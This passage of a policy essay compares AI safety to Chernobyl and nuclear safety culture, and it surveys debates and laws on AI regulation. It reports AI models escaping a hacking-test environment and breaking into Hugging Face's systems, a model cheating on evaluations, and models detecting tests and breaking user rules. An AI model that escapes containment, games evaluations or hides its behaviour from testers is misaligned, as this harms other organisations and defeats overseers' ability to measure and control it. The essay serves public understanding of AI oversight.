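Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants. He thought they should plan slowly and carefully and have several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). Some headlines described him as calling for regulation, including Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026), but the passages Constantin quoted are about how companies should run themselves. He also thinks losing control of AI could do more damage than a reactor disaster, according to Walla's *עובד OpenAI לשעבר* (2026).

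This advice fits the 1986 explanation of Chernobyl better than the 1992 one. If the operators caused the accident, the obvious remedy is more layers of protection against their mistakes. But the emergency shutdown was one of Reactor 4's layers, and it probably set off the explosion. A company that followed Robinson's advice would also need to check that each layer worked in the conditions where people would need it.

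OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also has a safety panel, led by the machine-learning researcher Zico Kolter, that resembles the internal safety units INSAG recommended. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of the company, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's group, particularly if it could hire staff and play a robust role, according to a profile of Kolter in Fortune (2025). INSAG had the same concern about nuclear companies, and one of its questions is how much support the senior safety manager gets and how that manager's standing compares with other department heads'.

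### The July 2026 incident

Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, complained that comparisons between AI and nuclear dangers rested on the hypothetical and unproven risk that current language models would soon lead to artificial general intelligence. A comparison of organisations can now start from an actual incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* both reported enough about the test to allow a comparison with Chernobyl, though neither made one.

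In both cases, the people running the test had deliberately disabled or reduced a protection. Chernobyl's staff blocked the emergency cooling, but this had no effect on the accident. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards to learn what the models could do without them. Those safeguards exist to prevent this kind of behaviour, so reducing them left OpenAI relying much more heavily on the test environment to contain the models. INSAG's advice to have someone independent examine a test beforehand seems to apply especially well to such a case.

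The writer Cal Newport, summarising Financial Times reporting, says early tests showed that OpenAI lacked the right safeguards to stop models from getting around a test's restrictions. Reportedly, someone warned the company that its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and staff were unsurprised when one happened. If this is accurate, it is the closest parallel with Chernobyl, where engineers had described the positive scram effect more than two years before the accident.

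OpenAI had better access to other organisations' experience than Chernobyl's staff, who knew practically nothing about the accident at Leningrad. In April, Anthropic, a competitor, had disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment after researchers told it to try. OpenAI had also had an earlier escape of its own. Nolan dates the disclosure of that escape to May, while Axios says OpenAI gave details the day before it announced the Hugging Face incident.

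The evidence about competitive pressure is weaker. According to Newport, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had used "increasingly aggressive training methods" in its race against Anthropic. Newport concludes that the company became careless because it was trying to catch up. Chernobyl's managers had no commercial rival, but they worked in a system that rewarded production, and they kept the reactor running for nine extra hours because the grid needed electricity. There is no direct evidence in either case that the pressure determined the decisions of the people in charge of the test.

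The two cases differ most in what the organisations disclosed. In both, the first public news came from someone else. Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible, and Swedish monitors detected the radioactivity from Chernobyl before the Soviet authorities had said anything. But OpenAI came forward the following week, named one of the models, and said it had lowered the safeguards itself, while the Soviet authorities did not acknowledge the positive scram effect until 1987. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the future of AI, told Nolan that outsiders needed to see more of what happens inside AI companies before something goes wrong.

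People also disagree about blame, as they did over Chernobyl. Newport blames OpenAI's "sloppiness". He thinks the models did what people had built them to do, and the company should have restricted them better. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who runs an AI safety nonprofit, emphasises the models more. He told Nolan that as models become more autonomous, they often break the rules users give them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that one of the two models involved in the incident tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure its abilities.

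Both explanations could be true, as they were at Chernobyl, but they call for different remedies. A more careful company could build a stronger test environment. That would not make the models any more likely to follow rules once customers were using them. An inquiry that looked only at OpenAI's safety culture could therefore give too little attention to the models, just as investigators in 1986 gave too little to the reactor.

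### Reactors and AI models

Much of nuclear safety culture depends on analysis. INSAG wanted operating procedures to be based on an analysis of the plant's safety, and staff to know the findings. Engineers can calculate what a reactor will do, at least in principle, and the RBMK's designers knew about its main defects. Nobody can make comparable calculations for an AI model, which weakens the case for AI companies copying the safety culture of nuclear plants.

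AI companies have to rely much more on tests and monitoring than nuclear plants do, and both are becoming less dependable. Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, according to Newtalk, and so may behave differently once they are in use. Fortune (2026) reported a related warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that one of the main methods for checking whether models are misbehaving is becoming less effective. Robinson wrote that AI companies do not know how to take enough care "but other people do". He was right about planning and backup, but those people learned to take care with machines that they could analyse and that could not detect a test.

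The gap between how well nuclear engineers understood their reactors and how well AI developers understand their models is smaller than it first appears. Before 1986 nobody had worked out the RBMK's void coefficient at low power, and even after the accident, Soviet models of the emergency shutdown disagreed widely. The designers did know that inserting the control rods could add reactivity, but those with the authority to act on that knowledge did not. An AI company could likewise fail to act on a warning from its own staff, however little it understood about its models.

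Some of INSAG's advice is also more important when people don't understand the system they are testing. A crew that understands its machine might be able to judge whether a changed test is still safe. A team that cannot predict what a model will do has less basis for that judgement, and so more reason to stop when a test departs from the plan. But the team cannot expect the same protection from stopping for review. INSAG could say with some confidence that reviewers would have found the RBMK's faults, because they could have recalculated the physics. Reviewers of an AI model can find faults by testing it, but they have no comparable way to show that none remain.

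## The "Chernobyl moment": would an AI disaster bring regulation?

Robinson hoped that AI companies would choose to copy nuclear plants. Other people doubt that companies or governments will do much until there is a disaster, which they call AI's "Chernobyl moment". Some people who use the phrase expect a disaster to finally make governments regulate AI. Others expect it to turn the public against AI so strongly that the technology stalls. Both could happen, but evidence for one prediction is not evidence for the other.

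### Disaster as the best case

Stuart Russell gave the fullest version of his story about the unnamed chief executive in a podcast interview, The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). The executive saw two possibilities, a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a much worse one in which people lost control of AI altogether. He had talked to governments and they would not regulate, so he considered the smaller disaster the best case. Russell said the smaller disaster could be an engineered pandemic, or an AI system crashing the financial system or communications.

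This is Russell's account of a private conversation, and nobody can check it. He told the story again in New Delhi in 2026, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, but that adds no independent support. The executive also had a motive to believe that only governments could stop the race, because that belief excused him from stopping. Russell does not want anyone to wait for a disaster. He told NDTV that governments should look at the risks and set an acceptable level for each.

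Geoffrey Hinton told The Guardian in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*. He had in mind an attack on the energy supply that causes a massive brownout and brings down the financial system. He thought the world could recover, and that the shock might make leaders "other than Trump" pay attention. He compared the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to the Three Mile Island accident, a warning that fell short of a real disaster, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026). In October, he had already joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

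Researchers in China have similar fears. Will Knight, a reporter who visited the country in the summer of 2026, said on a WIRED podcast that some of the Chinese researchers he met worried about AI in financial trading, where fast and opaque systems might set off a crash. At a conference in Beijing, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, told Knight that almost everyone in AI could agree that it "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Angus writes in *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence* that one Chinese researcher compared the AI race to driving ever faster on a narrowing road in thickening fog.

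These scenarios have little in common except the reaction people expect. A market crash might be over in an hour, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions. Governments would probably respond very differently. If criminals used AI to black out a city, for example, a government might treat it as a matter for the police and the power companies, and impose no new rules on the company that built the model.

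### Disaster as the end of the technology

A 2025 article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust, lead to heavy-handed rules and let China overtake the United States, much as accidents had held back nuclear power for generations. To avoid this, it recommended light oversight straight away, including a central system for reporting AI incidents and enough government experts to understand the models.

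Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, prefers the Hindenburg disaster to Chernobyl as a precedent. He said the German airship's fire in 1937 "destroyed global interest in airships" and that there is a real risk of something similar happening to AI. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* quotes him and cites a report in The Economist that the heads of AI companies share the worry.

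Russell expects a backlash as well as regulation. He told a conference in Singapore that after a Chernobyl-scale disaster people would say "shut it down", and that the trillions of dollars invested in AI would be wasted, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. Whether that would be bad depends on what one wants from AI. Just Security wanted to protect American progress. Hinton, who told Kennedy that there is a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity, wants to slow its development, so he would presumably mind a backlash less.

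Nuclear power is a better precedent than the Hindenburg for what would happen to AI after a disaster, because it was useful and hard to replace, and there are 40 years of evidence about what happened to it after Chernobyl. The Hindenburg is a poor guide because travellers lost very little by giving up airships. Aeroplanes were already overtaking airships in 1937, and two years later Pan American was flying passengers across the Atlantic. Companies that gave up AI would have nothing comparable to replace it with.

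### What governments did after 1986

Governments acted quickly to address secrecy about nuclear accidents. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two treaties. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a country to warn others promptly if radiation from an accident might cross its borders and endanger them. The other convention sets out how countries ask for and provide emergency help.

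Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* uses these treaties to argue that governments regulate new technologies after shocks, and rarely because of long abstract debate. The dates support this, but earlier debate mattered too. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Governments were unwilling to make them binding until Chernobyl, but the guidelines gave negotiators a starting point, without which five months might not have been enough to agree on the treaties.

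In 1989, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends experts from some plants to inspect others and keeps their findings confidential. It is a model for people who want AI companies to regulate themselves. AI companies know their systems better than any regulator, their staff may speak more frankly to fellow engineers, and an accident at one company would damage them all. But WANO works alongside national regulators that can close a plant, and most countries have no regulator with similar power over AI models. Nuclear operators also rarely compete for the same customers across borders, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would be showing their weaknesses to a direct rival.

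A treaty on the safety of the plants themselves took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it came into force in 1996. It requires countries to separate their nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power, which the Soviet Union had failed to do. Countries report on their own safety and question each other's reports, but the treaty has no penalties for those that do badly.

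The most direct response to the worst accident in the history of nuclear power was to modify the RBMK and keep using it. Soviet engineers made the main changes they had announced and cut the time for full insertion of the control rods to 12 seconds. The authorities kept the reactors running, including the three that survived at Chernobyl, where the last one closed in December 2000. Russia still had eleven RBMKs in operation at the start of 2012, according to Bellona's *The system built to manage Russia’s nuclear legacy is crumbling*.

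### Why countries built fewer reactors

To support its warning, Just Security linked Three Mile Island to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and said that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. It attributed the first figure only to "statistical analysis". The most likely source of both is *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2011), which examined nuclear construction in 123 countries from 1965 to 2000. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) found only a handful of statistical studies on the subject, so there were few other candidates.

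Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an event, in this case a country starting to build a nuclear plant. If a country had a 5 per cent chance of starting one in a given year, a 90 per cent fall would reduce that chance to about 0.5 per cent. The 90 per cent figure applies only to new plants, not to those already running.

Fuhrmann's study also does not show that the accident caused the whole fall. His model included other influences, such as economic development and energy security, but much changed after 1986. Oil prices had collapsed that year. Electricity demand in rich countries was growing more slowly than in the 1960s, and in the 1990s many governments opened their electricity markets to competition, which made investors warier of plants that took a decade to build. These changes are hard to separate from the effect of the accident in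 any comparison of the years before and after Chernobyl.

The figure for Three Mile Island is the weaker of the two. Csereklyei studied reactor capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that the accident had no negative effect worldwide. In the United States, utilities stopped ordering reactors for some 30 years after 1978, the year before the accident. The American industry never solved its technical and economic problems, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. Three Mile Island may have made a recovery less likely, but it cannot explain why the orders stopped.

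Comparisons between countries give better evidence that Chernobyl affected nuclear construction. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) reports that the worldwide slowdown came from longer construction delays in democracies, and that it was more pronounced in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. The economists Makarin, Qian and Wang also found that construction in the United States ended after the accident, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024). That alone proves little, because American companies were finishing plants they had ordered in the 1970s and would soon have run out of them anyway.

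Qian attributes the pattern to energy companies capturing the political process. Fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used Chernobyl to lobby against new nuclear plants. The pattern could also have arisen without political capture, because a country with plenty of coal can more easily do without nuclear power. Either way, the accident did more harm to nuclear power where there was a ready alternative and where opponents could delay construction.

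The backlash also harmed safety. According to Qian, countries that built fewer new plants kept older, less safe ones running for longer. Because nuclear power reduces coal use, the slowdown also increased air pollution. This matters to people who hope that a disaster would make AI safer, because the public anger after Chernobyl was directed mainly at new reactors rather than existing ones.

Countries reacted differently. Italy held a referendum in 1987 and then gave up nuclear power. Ukraine gets more than half its electricity from nuclear plants, according to the Kennan Institute. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes the country's efforts to extend the lives of its Soviet-era reactors. Worldwide, the number of operating reactors rose from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, which is less than one a year. Total capacity also kept growing, but more slowly than before, according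 to GZERO Media (2026). Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as one factor among several, which fits these figures much better than the idea that it crippled the industry by itself.

A backlash against AI would probably work differently. A reactor takes years to build on a site that needs official permission, so opponents have many chances to delay it, whereas a company can release a new model in a day. Data centres are easier to obstruct than model releases because they need land and electricity. AI also faces no obvious equivalent of the coal industry, which sold a rival product and had a strong interest in keeping nuclear power out.

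### Relying on a warning shot

In writing about AI risk, a "warning shot" is an incident serious enough to alarm people but not so large that nothing can be done afterwards. Some hope that a warning shot would lead to the rules that argument alone has not produced. The history of Chernobyl gives several reasons to doubt this.

People may draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. For six years, the standard international account of Chernobyl put most of the blame on the operators. A company might similarly blame a careless customer or a single engineer, and governments might then write rules for users even though the fault lay in the model.

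The mistake arguably did not matter much in practice, because Soviet engineers already knew about the control rods. The Soviet authorities had announced changes to the RBMK before their delegation blamed the operators in Vienna. The treaty on early notification dealt with Soviet secrecy, which everyone had seen, and did not depend on knowing why the reactor had exploded. An AI company, however, might not know why its model had caused a disaster, and then it could not quietly fix the fault while the public argued about something else.

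In some cases it may not be clear whether AI was involved. Early in the war on Iran in 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school and killed more than 160 people, many of them children. Tangermann reported that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude to select targets, but that the military refused to say whether AI had helped plan this strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, and cited press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. If AI did contribute, the death toll might have been high enough to make the strike a warning shot, but the dispute about the cause has allowed people to keep their previous opinions.

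Governments also need to be ready to use the opportunity. In 1986 they had the IAEA and its guidelines. In the United States, no institution is clearly in charge of evaluating AI models or deciding on their release, and no body in China has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. After a disaster, both governments would have to decide who was in charge while also deciding what to do.

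Finally, nobody can choose the size of the disaster. Russell's executive preferred a Chernobyl to a complete loss of control, but the same failure might lead to either. Smaller warnings are also easy to ignore. The Soviet Union did not act on the lessons of Three Mile Island, and Hinton thinks the July 2026 incident was AI's equivalent of that accident.

None of this refutes the executive's main point. He claimed only that governments would not regulate without a disaster, not that a disaster would be a good way to get regulation. The best test of that claim is what governments have done so far.

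### Laws passed without a catastrophe

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models without a catastrophe happening first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

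The executive was wrong if he meant that governments would do nothing. But he may have meant that they would not adopt the stricter rule Russell wants, which would make developers provide evidence that their systems are safe enough before anyone uses them, as drug companies and nuclear operators do. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. No state requires a company to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and it may well take a disaster to bring in such a rule.

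The July 2026 incident exposed a weakness in the state laws. Only California's was in force, and it probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. It treats loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured, and no deaths or injuries were reported at Hugging Face. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and not if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking ability, so the company could have argued that this provision did not apply either. The 1986 nuclear treaty has a more useful trigger, because a country has to give warning when radiation might reach its neighbours, before anyone knows whether it has hurt them. A similar rule for AI would require a report whenever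 a model got into someone else's systems.

### Official responses to the July 2026 incident

The Hugging Face break-in cannot have prompted President Trump's 2026 executive order on AI security, which asked companies to let the government examine new models before release. The administration issued the order in June, according to Tsinghua CISS, before the break-in happened. Earlier escapes, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in April, might have prompted it. The host of the WIRED podcast said that news of AI agents hacking other systems had forced officials to act, and the programme then played a clip about the order. The evaluations under the order are voluntary, and the Asia Society describes the process as contested and incomplete.

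Relations between the United States and China followed a similar course. According to Geopolitechs, AI safety returned to the two countries' public agenda partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Axios reported that the United States announced in September a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel serves much the same purpose as the 1986 notification treaty, and the two governments agreed to it without an AI disaster anywhere near the scale of Chernobyl.

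The European Commission's response is more clearly connected to the escapes. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can do so because the AI Act was already law, and its powers to evaluate models and fine their developers took effect on 2 August, shortly after the July incident. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Act does not apply to the stage at which the models escaped.
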